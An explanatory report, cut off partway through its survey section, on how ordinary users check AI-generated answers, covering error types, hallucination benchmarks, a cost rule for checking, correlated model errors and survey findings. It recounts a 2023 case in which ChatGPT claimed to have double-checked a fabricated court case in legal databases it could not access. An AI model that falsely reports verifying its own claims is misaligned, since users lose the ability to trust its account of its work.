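# How Laypeople Check AI-Generated Information, and Whether Routine Checking Is a Form of Governance

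## What it means for an ordinary user to check an AI answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose on almost any subject, including health, law and work. Some answers are wrong, and many readers have no expert knowledge of the subject. Checking means whatever such a reader does to find out whether an answer is correct before believing it, acting on it or passing it on.

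In April 2026 Sam Illingworth, a researcher who writes the newsletter *Slow AI*, asked Claude to summarise an academic paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had in fact run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, one supporting people with mental health needs and the other working with asylum seekers and refugees, and then analysed the poems for what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also got the year wrong.

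Illingworth (2026) admits in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the error was visible only because Illingworth had written the paper. The AI summary was well written, sounded as confident as an abstract, and gave a precise figure, which makes a sentence seem checked. A reader who did not know the paper could not have told from the summary alone that anything was wrong, but could have found out by opening the paper, probably quite quickly.

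### The terms

A *layperson* is a user without expert knowledge of the AI answer's subject, whatever their skill with computers. A programmer who asks about a rash is a layperson. The same person can be an expert on one question and a layperson on another. Illingworth is an expert on the poetry paper and may well be a layperson on tenancy law.

*Verification*, or checking, is any step a user takes to find out whether an answer is correct before believing it, acting on it or passing it on. This includes rereading the answer to see if it sounds plausible, asking the assistant where a claim comes from, opening the source, running a separate search and ringing a pharmacist. These steps differ a great deal in what they can reveal. Illingworth routinely asks for the original source of every number and every statement worth repeating, then opens it. Both steps matter because an assistant can invent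 a source or a quotation from one. Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to check a figure and maybe ten to read around it.

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal under uncertainty, whereas *reliance* is the behaviour of using its answer. The two usually go together, but someone in a hurry may paste in an answer they only half believe, and someone who trusts an assistant may still see a doctor. So a survey of how much people trust AI doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

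Users can rely on AI answers too much or too little. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer, as a teacher would by repeating the 27% figure in class. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right one, as the same teacher might by discarding an accurate summary of the next paper after that embarrassment. A habit of checking could in principle reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so counting the wrong answers caught is not enough to show that checking helps.

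*Trust calibration* is the match between how far a user trusts a system and how often it is right on that kind of question. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100 about cooking and 70 times in 100 about tax. A user who gives both kinds of answer the same confidence has poor calibration on at least one of them, even if that confidence happens to suit the average. (Researchers who test AI models also speak of a model's calibration, by which they mean how well it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. That is a property of the system, and the user's calibration is a separate matter.)

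### An answer one asked for, and content one comes across

A person who asks an AI assistant a question knows what they asked and where the answer came from. They can ask again in other words or ask for a source, but they don't yet know whether the answer is true. This situation matters most for this report, and it includes the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above some search results. A person searching Google may not have wanted an AI answer, but they still know what they searched for and can see that AI produced the reply.

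Checking is different for someone who comes across a photograph, video or article online and does not know who or what made it. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, separates two tasks. Authentication establishes that an item is what somebody says it is, for example that a photograph is a real photograph. Verification, in the report's narrower sense, means comparing sources to confirm the facts. In the report's example, a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel may be authentic, but the fragment may not come from an Iranian missile. Most people do neither task for most of what they see. They go by quick signals such as search ranking, other users' reactions and a professional-looking website, and generative AI has made the last of these very easy to fake.

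A careful user who leaves the chat window to check an answer on the open web has to judge unfamiliar websites, some of which may also be machine-made. Schellmann and colleagues raise this problem for reporters, who usually rely on websites, documents and voices on the phone, all of which can now be fabricated. There is no obvious reason why laypeople wouldn't face the same problem. Schellmann and colleagues also warn that a chatbot may repeat someone's carefully sourced claim without the sources. A user who gets no source has to find one before they can start checking.

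### The kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a false statement of fact, such as a wrong date, a wrong definition or a made-up percentage. *Hallucination* is the usual word for a plausible but false or invented statement in AI output.

Errors about sources are a separate problem because careful users look for sources when they check an answer. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users of fabricated quotes, studies and citations. A follow-up question can also produce a false confirmation. Willison's 2023 blog post *ChatGPT should include inline tips* reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT apologised, said it had double-checked, and confirmed that a court case named *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* existed and was in the legal databases. The case was invented, and ChatGPT had no access to legal databases at the time.

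Illingworth now hardly ever finds invented references, and instead finds overclaiming, where the source is real but the summary claims more than the source does. A summary may turn a correlation into a cause, or present a limitation that the researchers raised about their own work as a key finding. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised, in which most of the ten models generalised more broadly than the originals. Those models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the type of error. Overclaiming is arguably worse for a layperson than an invented reference, because the link works and the title fits, so only someone who reads and understands the passage will notice the error.

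A model learns from data up to a certain date and has no later information unless it searches the web, so its answer about a benefit rate or a visa rule may be out of date without any sign of it. Other answers are true in general but wrong for the person asking because they leave something out. OpenAI's help page mentions oversimplification and presenting one perspective as the absolute truth. A correct account of notice periods doesn't help a tenant if it describes another country's law.

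Sometimes the assistant answers a question the user did not ask. This can happen when an acronym has two meanings, or when the user leaves out a detail that an expert would have known to include. Every sentence in such an answer may be accurate, in which case a user who checks each one will not find the mistake. Laypeople are more exposed to this than experts because they are less likely to know which details matter.

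### How often the answers are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a measure that people often quote and easily misread. It comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including health and law. The questions are meant to be ones only an expert in the field could answer. The models get no web search or other tools and are told to answer only if confident. A second model grades the replies. For a question about the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted.

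From these grades the firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula counts only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model guessed wrong when it could have declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model guessed wrong on half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not on half of all questions.

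Current models differ widely on the test. Its present version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 results of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which can be used to work out what a user would more naturally want to know. The table does this for four models, with the figures for Claude Fable 5.2 taken from the benchmark's own page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures, and the last column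 leaves out partial answers and refusals.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of clear right or wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4–5% | about 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

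Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 despite a higher hallucination rate, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer occasions to guess. Argon gives the fewest wrong answers, but it fails to give a correct answer to about half the questions. The best assistant for a layperson depends on what they do with a wrong answer and how much they lose when the assistant refuses to answer.

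None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use. The benchmark's questions are much harder than most that people ask, and it forbids web search, which OpenAI's help page describes as available by default in ChatGPT. Both differences suggest fewer errors in ordinary use. But the benchmark's makers rewrote or removed ambiguous questions, which people ask all the time, so the test barely measures errors from missing context or misunderstood questions. The term "hallucination rate" also has no standard definition. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, within hours, 2%. The same model has a rate of 50% at Artificial Analysis, almost certainly because the two tests count different things.

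The models have clearly improved. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the two models that reached it, had a hallucination rate of 81%. If anything, the rise from 39% to 79% understates the progress, because Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. Illingworth warns that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them.

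### What the products tell their users

The makers of these systems ask users to check the answers. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the footnote under every Gemini conversation: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." The wording of such notices has become broader over the years. In 2023, ChatGPT's notice warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison thought this a massive understatement because it implied occasional slips and did not prepare users for a system that would invent details to defend an earlier error.

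Users who find the help pages get more guidance than the footnotes give. OpenAI recommends treating ChatGPT as a first draft, verifying quotes and data, and visiting links directly. Its guide *Responsible and safe use* tells users to check with a qualified expert before important decisions about health, law or money. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises against relying on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* warns that Claude can display quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact.

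The Gemini footnote is the same under a recipe as under a question about drug interactions. A user cannot tell from it which answers are likely to be wrong, how to check one, or whether the model tends to guess or to decline to answer. The advice to ask an expert is sound, but many people turn to an assistant because an expert is expensive or has no appointments soon. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, an entry in a library of design examples, presents the Gemini notice as a technique that could reduce overreliance, but adds that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users. Testing can show how users respond to the notices, but their legal effect is a separate question.

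In practice, the final check on an AI answer is left to the person who asked the question, who is often the least able to do it. Do people check, and does checking catch errors? In a 2026 study, Pyae described routine checking by users as "epistemic governance", meaning the upkeep of well-grounded belief through habitual checking. But governance in the ordinary sense requires somebody to set a standard, find out whether others meet it, and change their behaviour when they do not. Illingworth's check kept one false figure out of one person's work. Does a very large number of such checks, most of them private, amount to any control over the systems and the companies that make them?

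## Theory: when a check is worth making and what it can catch

Whether private checks together exert any control over AI systems depends partly on why people make them. Some argue that people check because they distrust an assistant, in which case checking should fade as assistants improve and users come to trust them. Others argue that people check out of habit, so checking may continue even as assistants improve.

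### Checking that follows from trust

The older account comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as an attitude, a definition that is now common. In their model, what people see and hear of a system shapes their beliefs about it, and those beliefs shape their trust. Trust influences whether they intend to rely on the system, and they act on that intention if time and effort allow. Using the system gives them new information, which shapes their beliefs in turn.

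Lee and See want trust to have two qualities besides good calibration. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes about as much as the system's ability does. If an assistant gets 95% of one kind of question right and 60% of another, and a user trusts it only slightly less on the second kind, that trust has poor resolution. Trust has *specificity* if it attaches to a particular function or moment, as when a user trusts an assistant's translations but not its arithmetic. A later review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also called *Trust in automation*, covered 127 studies and sorted the influences on trust into three layers: a person's general disposition, the situation, and what the person has learned from the system.

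Readers of this work usually conclude that more trust means less checking, and Lee and See offer support for that. People may monitor a system less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even if the system occasionally fails. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the laboratory, people whose only task was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures. Those who also had other tasks, and whose automation was very reliable, missed many more, and the result held for experienced pilots and for rare faults. Someone using an AI assistant nearly always has another task, which is whatever they wanted the answer for.

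Lee and See are more careful than the usual reading suggests. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because workload, self-confidence and effort also matter. In one experiment they review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected more of its failures than the others did (53.4% against 18.7%). Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. Reliance is also different from checking, since a user can check an answer, find it correct and then rely on it completely.

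### Checking as a standing practice

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) compares checking a chatbot's answer to proofreading a letter, which people do routinely before sending it, even if they don't doubt their spelling. Pyae argues that research on automation mostly concerned single decisions, where someone accepts or overrides a recommendation and often can't verify it at the time, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the question, ask for reasons or look the fact up. Pyae's survey found no detectable link between trust and checking.

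Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, suggest that checking takes effort at first but can become a partly automatic habit with training and frequent practice. They also think that fluent text makes people feel less need to check, so the habit would have to be strong enough to persist even when an answer is well written.

A general theory of human communication helps explain how trust and checking could go together. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together but still keep some watch on everyone's path,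 mostly without noticing.

This only partly supports the habit account. The pedestrian becomes more vigilant when somebody starts to weave about, whereas a proofreader also reads the lines that look fine. Casually watching the crowd also takes almost no effort, while opening a source and reading it takes a deliberate decision. Sperber and colleagues give good reason to expect that people can trust and check at the same time, but not that they will check at a steady rate.

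The two accounts differ most clearly in what should happen when something changes:

| What one observes | If checking follows trust | If checking is a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Some users trust the assistant more than others | They check less | They check about as often |
| A long run of right answers | Checking declines | Checking stays about level |
| The user discovers an error | Checking rises, then falls back as trust recovers | Little change |
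| A warning lowers trust | More checking | Little change |
| A new layout or a deadline disrupts the routine | Little change unless trust changes | Checking drops |

Comparing users with different levels of trust is the easiest test to run, but probably the least decisive. It could find no relationship between trust and checking even if trust does reduce checking. People who check often and keep finding correct answers may come to trust the assistant more, which would hide the effect. People with a lot at stake may choose an assistant they trust and still check its answers carefully. People who distrust AI altogether don't use it, so they are missing from any sample of users. Following the same people over time, ideally through records of what they did, would distinguish the accounts better.

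### When a check pays for itself

Neither account settles how much checking would be sensible. Missing some errors is not always a failure. Lee and See mention a proposal by Moray that imperfect monitoring can be optimal if it balances the cost of monitoring against the chance of a fault. Sperber and colleagues likewise think that the value of vigilance towards other people's competence depends on its cost and reliability. A simple rule follows from this. Check an answer when

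p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check.

Suppose a user asks an AI whether they can still cancel a £200 booking, and the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking the company's terms would catch 80% of errors and take five minutes, which is worth £1.25 if the user values their time at £15 an hour. (The numbers in these worked examples are illustrative.) The expected gain from checking is 5% × 80% × £200 = £8, well above £1.25, so the user should check. For a question about a £2 ingredient, with the same probabilities and checking time, the expected gain is only 8p, so the user should not check.

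By the same rule, a check is worth making only when the assistant's error rate is above c ÷ (d × L). For the booking, this threshold is about 0.8%, so the check would be worth making even if the assistant were right 99 times in 100. For the ingredient, the threshold is 78%. Differences in stakes can easily matter more than differences between assistants.

The rule leaves out the chance that a check will lead a user to reject a right answer. The expected loss from that should be subtracted from the gain. The rule also tends to leave out harm to others, because most people would estimate L as the loss to themselves. Someone who forwards a wrong answer about a medicine to forty relatives would bear little of any resulting harm, and so has less reason to check than the relatives would like.

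Suppose a new version of the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time instead of 5%, but its errors are subtler, so the same check catches 40% of them instead of 80%. For the £200 booking, the expected gain from checking falls to 80p, less than the five minutes it takes are worth, and a sensible user stops checking. Users who checked the old version's answers missed a fifth of the errors, so they acted on a wrong answer one time in 100. Without checking, users of the new version save five minutes per question but still act on a wrong answer just as often.

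That calculation assumes that users know the error rate, but they know only about the errors they have noticed. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and a user notices one error in ten, it will seem to be wrong 0.5% of the time. This is below the 0.8% threshold, so the user stops checking the booking answers, even though the true error rate is about six times the threshold and checking is still worthwhile. The user is then even less likely to discover that they have underestimated the error rate. Lee and See describe this loop, in which less monitoring leads to more trust.

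A habit might protect against this because a habitual checker keeps looking at answers that seem fine, but it also wastes effort on questions where only £2 is at stake. Fully checking an unsuspicious answer now and then may be a compromise that takes less effort. In one flight simulation that Lee and See describe, handing a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures. Occasional full checks could perhaps do something similar for users of AI assistants, though using a chatbot is very different from monitoring a simulated flight.

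### Checking only what looks wrong

Many people would say that they check an answer when it looks odd. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it misses most errors unless the user is very good at sensing which answers are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones look odd. The user then checks 120 answers, of which 30 are wrong and 90 are right. They catch at most 30 errors, because they never check the other 70 wrong answers.

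Suspicion helps the user find errors in this example. A quarter of the suspicious answers are wrong, which is two and a half times the error rate for all answers. But 70 of the 880 answers that looked fine are wrong too. That is 8%, only slightly below the overall rate of 10%, so looking fine is weak evidence that an answer is right.

To see when the policy makes sense, we can put these figures into the cost rule, assuming a check costs £1.25 and catches 80% of errors. If a wrong answer would cost less than about £6, even the suspicious answers aren't worth checking. Between about £6 and £20, only the suspicious ones are worth checking. Above £20, every answer is worth checking.

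Laypeople's suspicion may well be worse than this, because they often cannot judge the content of an answer directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The novice often cannot assess the arguments because they contain what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth the novice has no way to judge. A novice can still go by how well each expert argues, but Goldman warns that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A chatbot's answers are nearly always quick and smooth, so these signs hardly help laypeople tell right answers from wrong ones.

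Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2000, ordinary people could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If somebody keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that they have expertise without understanding it. Users can do the same with an assistant when the spreadsheet formula works or the train arrives. But ten working formulas are not evidence that the assistant's tax advice is right. Bad advice about a pension, for example, may not show for thirty years. Developers also replace their models often, so even a good record goes out of date.

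When readers cannot judge what a text says, they commonly rely on who said it. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a language model gives them almost nothing real to rely on, and that they may judge its manner instead. The sensible responses would be to consult other sources or suspend judgement. The argument seems right about any single sentence, which has no author with a reputation to lose, but a little too strong about the assistant as a whole, which has a record of right and wrong answers.

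### What each check can catch

In the cost rule, d is a single number, but in practice it depends on the kind of error. A check that catches nearly all invented references may catch no outdated rules.

Checking a claim against *one's own knowledge* takes the least effort. Sperber and colleagues argue that people understand a statement by calling up a few related beliefs, so they notice a clash with those beliefs with almost no extra effort. In their example, you believe that Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil is not a doctor. The check catches absurdities and contradictions with things the user knows. It fails where the user has no relevant beliefs, which is the layperson's position on most specialist questions. A teacher, for example, is unlikely to know anything that contradicts the claim that poetry boosts memory by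 27%. The check can also mislead a user whose own belief is out of date.

*Opening the cited source* exposes an invented reference at once, but it exposes overclaiming and misquotation only if the user also reads and understands the passage. If the citation is faithful, this check won't reveal that the source itself is wrong or old, or that the assistant left out a better one. People who see the links but never open them face another risk. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that an interface that merely signals that an answer has sources may create false reassurance.

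In an *independent search*, the user sets the answer aside and looks up the question. One version is *lateral reading*, which means leaving a website to see what others say about it before reading it closely. A search can catch false facts, rules that have changed and one-sided accounts. It can also show who paid for a source, which is often worth knowing. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

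Searches fail as checks when their results are less independent than they look. A tenant who asks an assistant about another country's law and then searches for the exact terms in its answer will probably find pages that agree with it. Several websites may have copied one another, and the AI Overview at the top of the results may repeat the assistant's mistake. In Goldman's example, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same place.

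*A second model.* Asking another assistant is quick, but its agreement is weaker evidence when the two models make the same mistakes, even though it still feels like confirmation. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they agree on a wrong answer at most that often because their wrong answers may differ. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, they agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time. An answer that both models give is therefore wrong at most about 1% of the time in the first case and nearly 6% in the second. In the cost rule, d falls from at least 90% to 50%.

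Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. With both rates at 10%, the formula gives 1% + 9% × ρ, so the 5% in the example implies a correlation of about 0.44.

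Choosing a second model from a different company may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one that is merely different.

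In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Those models are now old, and the pair was an extreme case, but a user could not have guessed that comparing their answers would reveal almost none of the mistakes on those questions.

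Goldman's argument about experts covers this situation. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a novice learns nothing new from a follower's agreement. A second opinion adds weight only if its holder is more likely to agree when the original claim is true than when it is false. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The practical point still holds for AI models, because researchers can measure the overlap in errors directly. In the example where the second model repeats half the errors, its agreement is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than it seems.

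Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but it does not show which one is right. A second model may also judge sources poorly. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected fabricated statistics shown in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. A user checking a long answer with a second model would probably do better to give it one claim at a time.

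*The same model again.* Asking the same question in a new conversation can expose an unstable guess. If the assistant gives three different dates, at least two are wrong. If it gives the same date three times, the user learns less, because a model can repeat a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's agreement with itself is evidence of correctness only under some conditions. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is an even weaker check, because the model's earlier answer is part of the input for its reply. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT claimed to have "double-checked" a court case that did not exist.

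An expert, such as a pharmacist or solicitor, can catch errors that don't show in the answer, because they can ask about things the user didn't know were relevant, such as another medicine, the date on a contract or the country. That makes an expert the best check for missing context and for an answer to the wrong question. Experts can be wrong too, and one who has just asked the same assistant adds less than the user thinks. The main obstacle is cost. Suppose a consultation costs £40 and catches 95% of errors, while opening a source costs £1.25 and catches 80%. If the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expert is worth the extra money only when a missed error would cost more than about £5,200. An error that led to a serious illness or an eviction could easily cost that much, but some people in that situation won't have £40 for a consultation.

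## Surveys and interviews: what people say they check, and why

Most American users of AI assistants say they check at least some of the answers, but figures across surveys range from 19% to 96%. Much of that variation seems to come from whom the researchers asked and how they phrased the question.

### How many say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on an online survey that Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that produces public-service advertising, ran from 8 to 14 May 2025. The 1,503 US adults surveyed matched the census on age, gender, race, region and income. In one question, respondents could say in their own words whether they checked results from generative AI and, if so, why and how. The question drew 951 answers, almost exactly the number of respondents who used generative AI. The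 researchers discarded 61 answers as irrelevant, leaving 890.

Of these, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% reported checking rarely or never. The 75% figure is imprecise because more than a third of that group said only that they check, which could be true of someone who checked a single answer months ago.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share. In the same month, the researchers had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,000 US adults who used ChatGPT, Gemini or another of nine listed AI systems at least monthly. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, whose assistant was on the list.) They asked how often people took each of seven steps, such as looking up more information online, reviewing the AI's sources or discussing the topic with a friend. They found that 94.7% sometimes verified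 answers, 1.4% always did and 3.9% never did.

Part of the gap comes from who was surveyed. YouGov turned away 1,586 people who used AI less than once a month, while Kelley and colleagues included anyone who used it even rarely. Kelley and colleagues also grouped the 52 people who rarely check with those who never do. Counting them as checkers, as Warren and colleagues appear to do, would raise the share who check from 75% to 81%.

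The list of steps probably explains most of the rest. It reminds people of things they would not have thought to mention, and it counts more things as checking. Someone who discusses an answer about a sore knee with their sister has taken one of the seven steps, whether or not they doubted the answer. A list also makes it harder to exaggerate. In the open question, 13% said they always check, compared with 1.4% in the closed one. The lower figure is more believable, because hardly anyone would look up every recipe and every reworded email.

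German surveys also show how much the wording can matter. dpa-AFX's *Nur jeder Vierte überprüft KI-Ergebnisse* (2025) reports a survey by the consultancy EY from the winter of 2024–25, in which 27% of German users said they check the texts, images or translations that AI produces. The average across all countries surveyed was 31%, with South Korea highest at 42% and France and Sweden lowest at 23%. *Internet-Suche im Wandel* (2025), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, reports a telephone survey of 1,156 people in autumn 2025, in which 57% of those who use AI to look for information said they check the answers before using them.

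People probably see less need to check a picture or a translation than a fact they looked up. This is a more likely explanation for the German figures than a doubling of checking in under a year. EY's comparison between countries is more reliable because everyone answered the same question, but people in some countries may feel more pressure to appear careful.

The lowest figure is for health information. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 English speakers from several countries in May 2024 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Only 63 of them had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, and 12 of those had cross-checked its answers. With a group that small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. Even 30% is well below the 49.5% who cross-checked health information from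 search engines.

A low rate of checking doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless with chatbots. Fewer than half of the 63 chatbot users followed the advice they got, compared with 63% of those who used a search engine, and a person who ignores an answer has little reason to check it. Questions about medication were also much less common with chatbots than with search engines. Yun and Bickmore interpret the low rates of checking and following together as a sign of caution. They may be right, but the survey doesn't show whether the people who followed the advice were the ones who had checked it.

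Nearly all these figures date from 2024 and 2025, when assistants made more errors. The users have changed too. Kelley and colleagues cite Ipsos polls in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% the following April. People who took up AI late may check more or less than early enthusiasts did.

### The pull towards a respectable answer

AI companies, employers and teachers all tell people to check AI answers, so it is a little embarrassing to admit to not checking. In *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, which covers the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey on news, the researchers warn that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check things.

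The pressure to say one checks is probably strongest where checking counts as good conduct. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), a study of university students, 91.6% endorsed verification. The item belonged to a set about responsible use, alongside awareness of the risks to academic integrity, so disagreeing would have come close to admitting misconduct.

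People do not always overstate their checking, however. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 18% of those who answered said they do not check, and one blamed laziness. This is probably easier to admit on an anonymous online form than over the telephone. If people overstate their checking by about the same amount whatever the subject, a survey can still show that they worry more about medical answers than about recipes. Surveys are much weaker evidence of how often people open a source, and records of behaviour are a better guide to that.

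### Which checks they report

When Kelley and colleagues asked how people check, 25% of those who answered mentioned comparing the result with other sources. They mostly meant search engines and websites, though some opened the links the AI gave. A few compared several AI tools or asked an expert. The 25% is a minimum because nobody prompted respondents to mention other sources, and somebody who wrote only "yes" may run a search every time.

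Warren and colleagues found a similar ranking. The most common steps were looking up more information online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. Comparing several chatbots and asking the AI how confident it was came last. This is fairly good news because different models often make the same mistakes.

Fewer people seem to open sources than these rankings suggest. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 markets said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news, so the share among users must be higher. Among chatbot users who click, 44% said they do it to verify facts.

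British figures show a similar pattern. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative study that Ipsos carried out for AOP, a publishers' trade body. Only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Publishers lose visitors when people don't click, so AOP has an interest in publicising a low number. But if users overstate how often they click, the true number is even lower, which makes the finding hard to dismiss.

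People who look at the sources may not look very closely. *When the source is a bot*, a Ben-Gurion University interview study about scientific information, found that participants often compared the answer with its sources to see whether the AI had summarised them correctly, but didn't check whether other sources agreed. They also often judged a source by whether they recognised its name, without evaluating the source itself. Comparing an answer with its sources can catch overclaiming, but recognising a name catches very little, because an assistant can misreport a famous journal as easily as an obscure one.

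In Yun and Bickmore's survey, people who had cross-checked a chatbot's answer about health mentioned Google searches, reputable health websites, papers, books and a podcast, but no doctor or other health professional. By contrast, 40 of the 132 people who described how they checked search engine results had consulted one. The chatbot group gave only 16 answers, so the difference may be due to chance. If it isn't, it is worrying, because people are skipping the check most likely to reveal that a general answer doesn't fit their own case.

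Some people don't know where to check information. The Reuters Institute asked what people would usually do if they wanted to check something important in online news that they suspected was false. The most common answer, given by 38%, was to go to a news source they trusted. Official sources and search engines were also popular, but 13% didn't know what they would do. People with little formal education were much less likely than the highly educated to name news media, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely not to know where to go. The question is about news in general and assumes that people are already suspicious, so it can't show how often they check AI answers. But the results suggest that telling people to double-check helps least those who know the fewest places to check. Respondents under 35 were also much more likely than older ones to say they would use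 an AI chatbot to check the news.

### Why they check

Warren and colleagues let people tick any number of reasons for double-checking. The most common was to be sure of information for their own use (58.5%), followed by making sure before passing it on (52.2%), testing the AI's accuracy (39.8%) and the importance of the subject (38.9%).

The second reason partly addresses the worry that people who forward a wrong answer bear too little of the harm to bother checking it. About half say they check before sharing. In the answers Kelley and colleagues collected, one person did not want to "look stupid" when others read their work, and another did not want to send a client something wrong. These answers suggest that people check because a mistake would embarrass them, even when it mainly harms others. This motive is probably stronger at the office than in a family chat, where nobody may ever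 trace the error.

Interviews allow people to explain what sets off a check. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Trust it or not*, an article that first appeared online in November 2024, identified four motives among users of generative AI:

- *Expectancy violation*: the answer is not what the user expected.
- *Task features*: the nature of the task calls for a check.
- *Personal involvement*: the matter concerns the user personally.
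- *Pre-existing attitudes*: the user already had a view of AI before reading the answer.

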